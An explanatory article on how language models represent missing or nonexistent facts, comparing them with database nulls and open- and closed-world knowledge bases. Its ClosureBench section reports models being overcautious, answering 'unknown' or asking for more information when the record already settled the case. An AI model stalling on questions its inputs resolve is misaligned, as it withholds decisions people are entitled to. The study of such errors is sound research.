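# How language models represent absent or unknown information, and what this means for honest abstention

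## How can one tell what a language model represents internally?

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people consult these much as they once consulted encyclopedias. People sometimes ask for facts that the model lacks or that don't exist, and models often answer anyway. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

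The six questions below look much alike, yet each lacks an ordinary answer for a different reason.

| Question | Why it has no ordinary answer | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Where was a certain obscure eighteenth-century parish clerk born? | He was born somewhere, but the model does not have the place | Unknown value |
| Who was Alan Turing's spouse? | Turing, the British mathematician, never married | No value |
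| What is the capital city of Albert Einstein? | People do not have capital cities | Inapplicable property |
| Where was the basketball player Wilson Brown born? | There is no such player | Nonexistent entity |
| Which country will win the men's football World Cup in 2050? | Nobody knows yet | Known unknown |
| According to this passage, when did Anna's bakery close? | The passage gives only the year it opened | Information missing from the input |

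The Wilson Brown example comes from an experiment in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The best reply differs from row to row. "I don't know" is honest about the parish clerk but misleading about Turing, because it implies that he had a spouse whose name the speaker doesn't know.

In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the words "Alan Turing married" to complete. The most likely continuation was "Sara Lavington", with a probability of 21%. Wikidata, a free volunteer-edited database, explicitly lists Turing's spouse as "no value", meaning that he had none. GPT-3 is several generations old, but newer models still use the arithmetic that led it to name somebody.

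### From the prompt to the next word

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the position of "spouse" can pick up something from "Alan Turing". A feed-forward block then works on each position separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe each layer as adding to a running total:

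hidden state after layer *n* = hidden state after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is this total for one token at one layer. In a large model it is a list of several thousand numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a large matrix, which yields one score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

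*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token by exponentiating its score and scaling the results to add up to one. Since an exponential is never zero, every token receives some probability, and the model has no equivalent of an empty cell in a database. Even "I don't know" is a string of tokens that has to score higher than the alternatives. When Razniewski and colleagues had GPT-3 complete "the first woman on the moon was", it produced the names of Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, astronauts who never landed there.

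A model's output probabilities carry information about how reliable its answers are. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. But calibration does not show why confidence is low. When asked to name someone's spouse, a model may spread probability thinly over many names because it does not know the spouse's name, or because the person never had a spouse. Finding any trace of that difference requires looking at the model's hidden states.

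### Probes, directions and features

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes people who never married from people who did. The researcher runs many prompts about spouses, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and labels each one. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the saved numbers, while the model itself stays frozen. The linear version has the form

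*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the weights the probe learns, and *g* converts the resulting score into a prediction. The researcher then tests it on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

A simpler tool skips the fitting. One averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h* for never married) − mean(*h* for married)

The result is a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property seems to vary. For example, in a toy model whose hidden states have two numbers, two never-married prompts might give (4, 3) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 3), and two married prompts might give (0, 1) and (0, −3), with mean (0, −1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives *d* = (3, 4). Dividing *d* by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The score of any new hidden state is 0.6 times its first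 number plus 0.8 times its second.

Suppose we test the detector on four new prompts. The two about never-married people give (4, 2) and (3, −1), which score 4.0 and 1.0. The two about married people give (2, 1) and (1, −2), which score 2.0 and −1.0. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case (here, a never-married person) scores above a random negative one. The score of 4.0 beats both married scores, while 1.0 beats −1.0 but loses to 2.0. The detector therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require a cut-off, but it can make a detector look better than it is in use, where a cut-off is needed and the right one may change from one set of questions to the next.

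Cosine similarity compares two directions while ignoring their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so unrelated directions should score near 0, and even 0.1 is more than chance. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) use cosine to test whether a model's direction for "this question has no valid answer" matches its direction for refusing harmful requests.

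Averaging the differences between matched pairs of examples gives an overall direction, but the average can hide disagreement among the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the cosine between each pair's difference and the overall direction. If those cosines are low, the overall direction describes most of the pairs poorly.

All of this assumes that models represent properties along straight lines. Barez and colleagues treat that as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others. When a linear probe fails to find a property, the model may still represent it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of sentence structure, which a nonlinear probe recovered more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages.

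Probes and mean differences can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is an additional network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

with nearly all the *z* values at zero. Its training objective adds two penalties, one for reconstructing *h* badly and one for making the *z* values large, and the second pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which leaves room for wishful labelling.

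### Decodable, used and reportable

A successful probe supports only the claim that the information can be decoded from the hidden state. When Du and Hu write that "the model knows" a question is impossible, they mean that the hidden state contains a linearly accessible signal before the model generates anything, and they add that the model may not use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter standard for the word "encode". The reading must reverse when a minimal change to the question reverses the right answer, and control readings along random directions must stay at chance.

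To show that a model uses the information, one has to interfere with it. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

In the toy model, moving the married state (1, −2) five units along (0.6, 0.8) gives (4, 2), the state of one of the never-married prompts. If a similar shift made a real model start replying that the person never married, the direction would have a causal effect on behaviour. One can also subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. A change in the output is then evidence that the model uses the direction, but an unchanged output is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

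Steering often requires a large change to the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a vector about twice as long as the hidden state in the layers where they applied it. A change that large might alter behaviour whatever its direction, so they repeated the experiment with ten random features from the same dictionary for comparison.

Experiments have found differences between the information a probe can decode from a model and the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sorted features into those a probe relied on, those the model's output was sensitive to, and those in both groups. Removing the shared features flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers,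 the image patches containing the objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could easily read the count from the same patches, but they no longer influenced the answer.

A model that gives no answer or a wrong one can still hold information that a simple classifier can recover. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to identify which capabilities a query requires along three axes. The probes got all three right for 94.02% of queries. The model itself, asked in words and shown four examples, did so for 68.04%. For 29.6% of queries, the probes were fully right and the verbal answer was not, while the reverse was true for only 3.6%. The difference in preparation may explain part of the gap, since the probes were trained on the labelling scheme and the model saw only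 four examples of it.

A model can report its internal state correctly without observing it, because it can often infer the right answer from the prompt alone. If it says it does not recognise the name Wilson Brown, it may be drawing on an internal signal of unfamiliarity or merely on the fact that the name sounds ordinary. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected the representation of a known concept into a model's hidden states and asked the model what it noticed. In some scenarios, models detected the injection and named the concept correctly. Others have found no advantage for self-inspection. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than that of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that models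 can access their internal states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

### Silence or an explicit marker

Suppose that the hidden state for "Alan Turing's spouse" differs from the one for a married mathematician's spouse. The difference could be only that features for a particular partner become active for the married person, while nothing becomes active in their place for Turing. Or the model could have an explicit marker, a feature meaning roughly "there is no such person" that becomes active for Turing. This is similar to the difference between leaving a database cell blank and writing "none" in it.

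Whether a model represents the lack of a partner with inactive partner features or with an explicit marker matters because the softmax always assigns probabilities to next words. If the partner features are merely inactive, general associations with "married" may be enough to make some plausible name the most likely next word. A marker would give later layers a definite signal to turn into "never" or "nobody".

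A probe alone cannot show whether a model has a feature that represents absence or only lacks the features for the missing thing. For example, the partner features might have strength 3 for every married person and 0 for everyone else. A probe that puts a negative weight on that strength would separate the two groups perfectly, even though nothing in the hidden state represents absence.

There is some evidence that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, handle missing information badly, at least when it is missing from the input text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 66.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both omissions and false alarms. When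 the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap, its score rose to 83.3, and the average relative gain across three models was about 42%. Their explanation is that attention operates on positions in the text, and a deletion leaves no position for it to operate on. However, the markers also show where the deletions are, so some of the gain may come from an easier task.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes for errors. Verification confirmed 32.2% of the candidate findings about a wrong dose, which can be quoted from the note, compared with 6.1% of those about an omission.

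The search for a marker in hidden states can start with a sparse autoencoder. Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each feature was active on names the model could recall facts about and on names it could not, then subtracted one rate from the other. A feature that is active mainly when the information is missing is a candidate marker, which steering can then test. If the candidate marks the absence of a spouse, adding it to a prompt about a married person should make the model say that the person never married. If the model instead represents absence by silence, with no marker, deleting the partner features should be enough. Finding no candidate would not establish silence, because sparse autoencoders sometimes let a narrow feature absorb a broader one. A general "no spouse" feature could fail to appear for Turing because a feature specific to Turing had absorbed it.

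## How do databases distinguish kinds of missing values?

Database designers have argued since the 1970s over whether to leave a cell blank or write "none" in it. A relational database stores data in tables, usually with a row for each thing and a column for each property. Edgar F. Codd, who devised the relational model at IBM, introduced a marker called null for cells that hold no value. He meant it to represent both "missing information and inapplicable information". SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, adopted null in 1986 and still has only one such marker.

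If a database uses a single marker for all missing values, an empty spouse cell might mean that nobody entered the name or that the employee is single. Codd addressed this problem in a December 1986 article in *SIGMOD Record* and gave his full solution in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990). He replaced null with two marks. An A-mark means that the property applies but the value is missing, as when nobody has recorded an employee's birth date. An I-mark means that the value is, in Codd's words, "unknowable rather than unknown" because the property does not apply, as with the sales commission of an employee who cannot earn one.

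Anyone with permission to edit a column could replace an A-mark with a value, since that only filled a gap. But replacing an I-mark needed special authorisation, because it contradicted what the database already recorded about that employee.

Codd also needed four truth values: true, false, and a separate kind of "maybe" for each mark. Suppose a search looks for employees born after 1950 or earning more than 1,000 in commission, and one employee's birth date has an A-mark and commission an I-mark. The result is the "applicable" maybe, since learning the birth date could still make the condition true. If the search used "and" instead of "or", the result would be the "inapplicable" maybe, since no birth date could make the condition true. One flaw in the scheme is that "not (P or Q)" and "(not P) and (not Q)", which mean the same in ordinary logic, can receive different truth values, because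 Codd's tables make "inapplicable or false" false but "inapplicable and true" inapplicable.

Database vendors never implemented the two marks, largely because of the extra complexity, according to Baclawski (2016) in *The Meaning of Null in Databases and Programming Languages*. He also thinks two marks are too few. A value may be null because a customer has not yet made a choice, or because a form has no suitable option. He also gives the example of a field that should hold 1 if P = NP, a famous question about computation that was unsolved when he wrote, and 0 if not. That value is a known unknown, missing from every database and impossible to look up.

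### Three readings of a null

*Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (Franconi and Tessaris, 2022) describes the three meanings that database theorists have given to null.

| Reading | What a null in the spouse column means |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The employee has a spouse, but the database lacks the name |
| Nonexistent, or inapplicable | The employee has no spouse |
| No information | Either of these could be true |

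Zaniolo (1984), in *Database relations with null values*, proposed the "no information" reading, which is useful because whoever fills in a table often cannot tell whether a missing value is unknown or nonexistent. Gottlob and Zicari, in the 1988 conference paper *Closed World Databases Opened Through Null Values*, give the example of an employee called O'Brian, whose company has no record of whether he has a telephone. A null meaning "unknown" would imply that he has one, and a null meaning "nonexistent" would imply that he doesn't. They also point out that the only null in most commercial systems of the time meant "unknown", so adding a new employee without a number implied that the employee had exactly one.

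Zaniolo showed that the usual operations on tables still work under his reading. He also ranked rows by how informative they are. If a table lists Smith in computer science with the number 5512, a second row with Smith, computer science and a "no information" null adds nothing, so the database can drop it. But users can lose partial knowledge, as Gottlob and Zicari note. If the clerk knows that Victor has no telephone, a database with only Zaniolo's null cannot store that fact.

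Many authors treat "nonexistent" and "inapplicable" as synonyms, as the table does, and Codd put the spouse of an unmarried employee under "inapplicable". This blurs the difference between "no value" and "inapplicable property", because an unmarried employee might have a spouse next year, while Albert Einstein could never have had a capital city. The term "nonexistent" is clearer if reserved for people and things that do not exist at all.

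Databases usually handle inapplicable properties and nonexistent entities without nulls. A well-designed table of people has no column for capital cities, so a query for Einstein's capital fails with an error. A nonexistent entity has no row. Codd's rules also forbid nulls in the primary key (the column or columns that identify each row), so that nobody can record facts about an unidentified object. A search for Wilson Brown, the invented basketball player, returns an empty result, but so does a search for a real player whom nobody has entered.

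The difference between a value that is missing and one that does not exist also matters in practice. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (Razniewski, 2014) illustrates this with a story about a program that checks whether school results are complete and crashes on a null grade. Some grades are null because the teacher has not decided yet, which makes the results incomplete, while others are null because the course is ungraded and nothing is missing. The administrator has to redesign the tables to distinguish the two cases.

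### SQL's third truth value

SQL has one null and three truth values: true, false and unknown. Any ordinary comparison with a null, such as "null = 30", gives unknown, and so does comparing a null with itself. Conditions combine as follows, in either order:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
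| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. If false counts as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, AND takes the smaller number and OR takes the larger.

Consider a small table of employees and their spouses' ages.

| Employee | Spouse's age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 30 |
| Ben | 41 |
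| Clara | null |

A user might query for every employee whose spouse's age either is 30 or is not 30. For Ana and Ben, one half of the condition is true, so the whole condition is true. For Clara, both halves are unknown, and SQL evaluates "unknown OR unknown" as unknown. SQL returns only rows for which the condition is true, so it leaves Clara out.

Suppose a query selects everyone whose husband's age is 30 or is not 30, and Clara's row has a null for her husband's age. SQL leaves her out. If she has a husband whose age is missing from the database, this is wrong, because he must be either 30 or some other age. If she is single, it is right, at least if "is not 30" means having an age other than 30. SQL gives the same answer in both cases because it uses the same null for both.

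Codd knew that his own logic also has this problem. He called the result of a similar query about missing birth dates "incorrect, but not traumatically incorrect". He thought such queries were rare and proposed simply warning users against them.

Franconi and Tessaris show that SQL's null does not consistently follow any of the three readings. If null meant "unknown", a query for rows in which a column equals itself would return every row, since any value equals itself, but SQL leaves out rows where the column is null. The "no value" reading explains that result but not what happens when a query asks for a column containing the value "a" and a null. SQL returns both, although under the formal theory of that reading the more informative "a" makes the null redundant. Under the "no information" reading, a condition such as "column = NULL" should match every row, because the null could stand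 for any value, yet SQL returns nothing. Franconi and Tessaris summarize the behavior informally by saying that an SQL null is never equal or unequal to anything, including itself.

### Possible worlds and certain answers

Database theory has a standard for judging such answers. Let *D* be a database with nulls, and let *W*(*D*) be the set of complete databases that *D* could stand for, which theorists call its possible worlds. Let *Q*(*D*′) be the set of answers that a query *Q* returns in a complete database *D*′. The certain answers are those that appear in every world:

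cert(*Q*, *D*) = ⋂ { *Q*(*D*′) : *D*′ ∈ *W*(*D*) }

Libkin (2015) describes them as the answers that do not depend on how one interprets the unknown data. The set of worlds depends on what the null means. Gottlob and Zicari use a dummy symbol, ⊥, to fill the cell in a world where no value exists. For the query "age = 30 OR age is not 30", the three readings of Clara's null give these results:

| Reading of Clara's null | Possible worlds | Certain answers |
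|---|---|---|
| Unknown | One for each age her spouse could have | Ana, Ben, Clara |
| No value | A single world, with ⊥ in the cell | Ana, Ben |
| No information | All of the worlds above | Ana, Ben |

For a simpler query, for employees with a spouse aged 30, Ana is the only certain answer under every reading. Clara is a possible answer under "unknown" and "no information", so an honest reply about her would be "maybe". Under "no value" she is definitely not an answer, so the honest reply would be "no".

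SQL can also return answers that are not certain. Suppose a shop has orders 1 and 2 and has received two payments, one for order 1 and one whose order number is null. A query that uses NOT EXISTS to find orders without a matching payment returns order 2, even though the second payment may well be for that order. Computing certain answers exactly would avoid such mistakes, but it can take far too long on large databases. *Incomplete and inconsistent data*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2018), describes SQL's three-valued logic as "efficient and used everywhere".

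A database can also record partial information about a missing value. Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *On the Codd Semantics of SQL Nulls*, describe marked nulls, which carry labels. Writing ⊥₁ in the age column for both Alice and Bob records that they are the same age without giving the age. (The label makes ⊥₁ a placeholder for an unknown value, unlike the plain ⊥ above.) SQL's single null cannot express this. If both ages are null, an SQL query for pairs of people with the same age won't match Alice with Bob, or even with herself.

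### Why "no value" counts as complete knowledge

People often speak of missing information as if it were a single scale running from ignorance to knowledge, with every null at the ignorant end. The theory of partial information orders the nulls differently. Havinga, Dijkstra and de Keijzer (2010), in *Adding HL7 version 3 data types to PostgreSQL*, summarise the idea, which ranks each symbol by the possibilities it leaves open. For the age of Clara's spouse, with ⊥ again meaning that there is none, the possibilities are:

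- no information: {⊥, 18, 19, 20, …}
- unknown: {18, 19, 20, …}
- no value: {⊥}
- the value 30: {30}

One description is more informative than another if its set is a proper subset of the other's. "Unknown" is therefore more informative than "no information", because it establishes that there is a spouse. The value 30 is more informative than "unknown". "No value" is as complete as "30", because its set, {⊥}, also has only one element, leaving nothing more to learn about that cell.

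The sets for "unknown" and "no value" do not overlap. Someone who believes that Clara has a spouse of unknown age cannot change this to "no value" by learning more about the spouse, only by giving up the belief that the spouse exists. Codd's stricter rule for editing I-marks reflects the same difference between filling in a missing value and withdrawing a claim.

The ordering also explains why "I don't know" is the wrong answer when someone asks who Turing's spouse was. Someone who knows that he never married has as much information as someone who can name another mathematician's wife.

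Some fields distinguish many more kinds of missing value. HL7, a standard for exchanging medical records, has 15 "null flavours" arranged in a hierarchy, with the most general, "no information", at the top. "Unknown" includes "asked but unknown" and "not asked", which a doctor may want to tell apart. "Masked" means that the information exists but the sender is withholding it. When a system combines two different flavours with AND, the result is their closest common ancestor in the hierarchy. "Asked but unknown" and "not asked" give "unknown", while either of them with "not applicable" gives "no information". Nine of the flavours can occur in true-or-false fields, so together with true and false, the logic has eleven truth values and 121 possible pairs. This complexity helps explain why vendors were reluctant to adopt Codd's proposal for more than one kind of null.

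### Closed and open worlds

A null marks where a value is missing, but most missing facts have no null because nobody ever created a row for them. This is especially true of knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store facts as triples of subject, property and object, for example (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). If no triple gives a person's spouse, a program that uses the knowledge base needs a rule for interpreting the absence.

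The closed-world assumption treats everything absent from the knowledge base as false. The open-world assumption treats it as merely unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, write *K* for the available knowledge base and *K*ⁱ for an ideal one that contains every true statement in its domain. The closed-world assumption is then:

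(*s*, *p*, *o*) ∉ *K* ⇒ (*s*, *p*, *o*) ∉ *K*ⁱ

Their running example is a small knowledge base that lists only Polish citizenship for Curie. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The closed-world answer is correct here, but the same system would also answer "no" for French citizenship, which she did hold. An open-world system avoids that error, but it can never answer "no".

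The closed-world assumption suits a payroll, where every employee has a record, while the open-world assumption suits a web-scale collection. Many cases fall in between, so researchers developed local, or partial, closed-world assumptions, which treat only some parts of a knowledge base as complete. A common version assumes that if a knowledge base lists at least one object for a property, it lists them all. This often holds in practice, but in the Curie example it would wrongly rule out her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because the knowledge base lists two other awards. It also cannot identify "no value", because it does not apply when the knowledge base lists no objects for a property.

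A completeness assertion shows that values missing from a list are false. If an editor certifies that the list of Curie's advisees is complete, and Louis de Broglie is not on it, one can infer that she did not advise him. Certifying an empty list as complete is equivalent to recording "no value", as is stating that the number of true values is zero.

Editors cannot certify everything by hand, so researchers have tried to infer completeness from patterns in the data. Some properties, such as birth date, apply to everybody, so a missing entry must be an unknown value. A missing spouse could be either an unknown value or no value, because not everybody marries. One method combined several signals, such as how famous a person is, and predicted completeness with F1 scores of 90% to 100% for nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was having a spouse, which much of this literature uses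 as an example.

Wikidata has two explicit markers for missing values. "Unknown value" means that a value exists but nobody has identified it, as with the author of an anonymous book, and "no value" means that there is none, as with Turing's spouse. Wikidata generally follows the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the database may still be true, so a "no value" statement makes an exception for one property of one item. Gottlob and Zicari proposed the reverse, a closed database with an "open" null that marks where the closed-world assumption should not apply. Researchers have since given language models explicit closure rules to follow, and in the LM-KBC task, models fill in a knowledge base and are supposed to give an empty answer where no object exists.

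Freebase, a collaborative knowledge base whose owner Google bought in 2010, had a similar pair of markers, "Has Value" and "Has No Value". Chah (2018), in *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?*, calls them workarounds. To record that Plato's birth date was unknown, Freebase reversed the normal order of a triple and linked the property to Plato through "Has Value". Chah suspects that the markers were an afterthought, and notes that they could not express a date that was either 1900 or 1901. The information panels in Google's search results, which drew on this data, rarely showed that a value was unknown or nonexistent, even where an editor had recorded it.

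### Should databases have nulls at all?

C. J. Date and Hugh Darwen, two of Codd's most prominent colleagues, concluded that null was a mistake and called for its removal. Darwen labeled three-valued logic "The Real Culprit" in his 2012 University of Warwick lecture, *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*. In an appendix to *SQL and Relational Theory*, Date recommends splitting tables until no cell is empty, so that all queries can use ordinary two-valued logic.

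*No More Nulls!* (Wang, 2023) illustrates the method with a table of authors, institutes and addresses that has no address for Chamberlin and no institute for Boyce. Wang splits it into a table of institutes and a table of addresses, leaving Chamberlin out of the addresses and Boyce out of the institutes.

The standard objections to splitting tables are that queries have to join the pieces back together, which makes them slower and harder to read, and that the method needs at least one column that is never empty to link the pieces. Wang addresses the first objection with a compiler that lets programmers write queries as if the tables were split, then translates them into standard SQL and runs them on the original table. He addresses the second with a hidden row number. Baclawski harshly criticises the confusion nulls cause, but thinks they remain useful because they let a database reorder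 and parallelise the steps of a query. Raising an error at each missing value would interfere with this.

Libkin and Peterfreund (2023), in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic*, keep null but drop the third truth value. In the basic version of their scheme, any ordinary comparison with a null is false. They report that people in a user study consistently preferred the scheme's results to SQL's for queries where the two differ. Wang objects that for Clara, whose age is null, "age ≠ 30" is then false while "NOT (age = 30)" is true. A more complex version of the scheme addresses this. The oddity is perhaps less damaging than it looks, since English has the same ambiguity. "Her husband isn't 30" usually implies that she has a husband, but "it isn't the case that she has a husband aged 30" does not.

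The critics have a good case against SQL's logic, but their alternative still requires somebody to record explicitly why a value is missing. In Wang's split tables, Chamberlin's absence from the list of addresses could mean that he has no address or that nobody wrote it down, just as a null could. A designer can distinguish the reasons by adding a table for each, such as one for unmarried employees and one for employees whose spouse's name is missing. Date's approach allows for as many kinds of missing information as the designer wants. The table names then record the reason, as Codd's marks do.

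### Does a language model have anything like these markers?

In a 2021 paper comparing language models with knowledge bases, Razniewski and colleagues argued that a model has no counterpart to Wikidata's "no value". They wrote that its latent representations "inherently lack awareness of cases where no object exist". Their evidence came from GPT-3, which supplied a bride for Alan Turing, who never married, and women astronauts for a moon landing that never happened. It also completed "Alan Turing and his wife" with "Sara Turing", his mother's name.

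The examples show only what GPT-3 wrote, so they don't establish the claim about its latent representations. The prompts were also leading. "Alan Turing and his wife" presupposes a wife, and in ordinary text a name would naturally follow, so a model that represented Turing as unmarried might still produce a name. Finding out whether the hidden states of language models distinguish "no value" from "unknown value" therefore requires experiments on those states, and behavioural tests in which "nobody" is a natural answer.

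The comparison with databases should not be taken too literally, because a language model has no schema. A database's schema is a fixed list of tables and columns, so each missing value has a definite place where an editor can write "no value" for later queries to read. Razniewski and colleagues count the lack of a schema as an advantage as well as a weakness. GPT-3 correctly named several people who had worked with Turing, although the major knowledge bases had no property for working with a colleague. But because any phrase can introduce a new property, a language model has no cell in which to put a marker, and there is no way to list which facts it holds and which it lacks.

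Because a language model has no schema, it also lacks the structure that databases use to distinguish kinds of missing information. In a database, an inapplicable property has no column, a nonexistent entity has no row, and an unknown value is an empty cell in an existing row and column. A language model receives questions about all three as tokens and processes them through the same layers. If it distinguishes them, it must have learned to do so from text, and it has to make the distinction again for each question.

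## Do models answer differently when information is absent for different reasons?

A language model has no schema, so it has to infer from each prompt what a missing fact means. The most direct test is to compare its answers to questions that differ only in why the information is missing. This test needs no access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models as well as open ones.

### Following a stated rule

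In *ClosureBench* (2026), Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi kept a set of records fixed and changed only the rule for interpreting missing facts: open-world, closed-world or local closed-world. Under the local rule, a missing fact counts as false only if the prompt lists that type of fact as complete.

In one scenario, the model is told that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests, and that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The prompt doesn't mention whether Service F has approval. The model must say whether "Service F may deploy to production" is true, false or unknown. Permission to deploy doesn't follow from the record, and the answer depends on the rule.

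| Rule in the prompt | Types of fact listed as complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | None | Unknown |
| Closed-world | All | False |
| Local closed-world | Deployment approval and permission to deploy, but not others | False |

The typical mistake is to answer "unknown" in the last row. In other scenarios the local list leaves out the fact in question, so "unknown" is correct.

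The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each asked under three rules (open-world, closed-world and local), for a total of 960 questions. In 128 scenarios the record settles the answer, so it is the same under every rule. These controls check basic reasoning, but they also inflate the overall score. A model that ignores the rule and answers "unknown" whenever a fact is missing would score 70%, even though it never distinguishes "unknown" from "false". It would get all 384 control questions right. In the other 192 scenarios, it would get every open-world version right, every closed-world version wrong, and half of the local versions right, which makes 384 + 192 + 96 = 672 correct answers out of 960.

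Core switch accuracy removes this advantage. It is the share of the 192 scenarios in which a model gets all three versions right, so the model that ignores the rule scores zero. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs, and its last two columns cover the local rule.

| Model | Overall | Core switch | Right when the answer is "false" | Right when the answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
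| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

Mistral Medium has a nearly perfect overall score, but it misses more than two in five of the local questions whose answer is "false". Under the local rule, it and the two DeepSeek models err only by being too cautious, treating a question as unresolved when the prompt has settled it. Llama 4 Maverick scores nearly perfectly, so the questions are unlikely to be unclear or mislabelled.

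Excessive caution can also lead to wrong decisions when a model has to act. In a variant where the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more in over 20% of the cases where the complete record already justified a denial. In another variant, a conversation first declares every type of fact complete, then shortens the list of complete types. In half of the cases, the shortened list still covers the fact in question, so the answer should stay "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of those cases. It got 50% of the conversations entirely right, which is what a model would score by going back to "unknown" whenever the list shrank, regardless of what remained on it.

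ClosureBench generates its prompts from templates and always states the rule for treating missing facts. It therefore measures whether a model follows that rule, and a model could do well without being able to judge for itself when a missing fact means "no".

### Judging whether a source is complete

When a name is missing from a list, the reader has to judge whether the list is complete and covers the right things. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this judgement. In one question, the model sees a list of paper titles, none containing "calibrated retrieval", and has to say whether any paper at the conference, across all its tracks, had that phrase in its title. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". The answer is also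 "unknown" if the list is a complete index of only the main track, because such a paper could be in another track.

Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope of the evidence. When the evidence doesn't mention the thing asked about, "no" is justified only if

the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*), and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*).

The main test consists of 2,500 pairs of items. The two items in each pair share a question and a list of facts, but only one item's source justifies answering "no". Min and colleagues call it over-closure when a model answers "no" but the source doesn't settle the question, and under-closure when it answers "unknown" but the source does settle it. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

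| Model | Over-closure (%) | Under-closure (%) | Pairs correct (%) | Pairs correct with the rule and step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 | 70.9 |

The first three columns of figures come from a plain prompt. For the last column, the researchers explained when "no" is justified and had the model reason before answering. All three models are fairly small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

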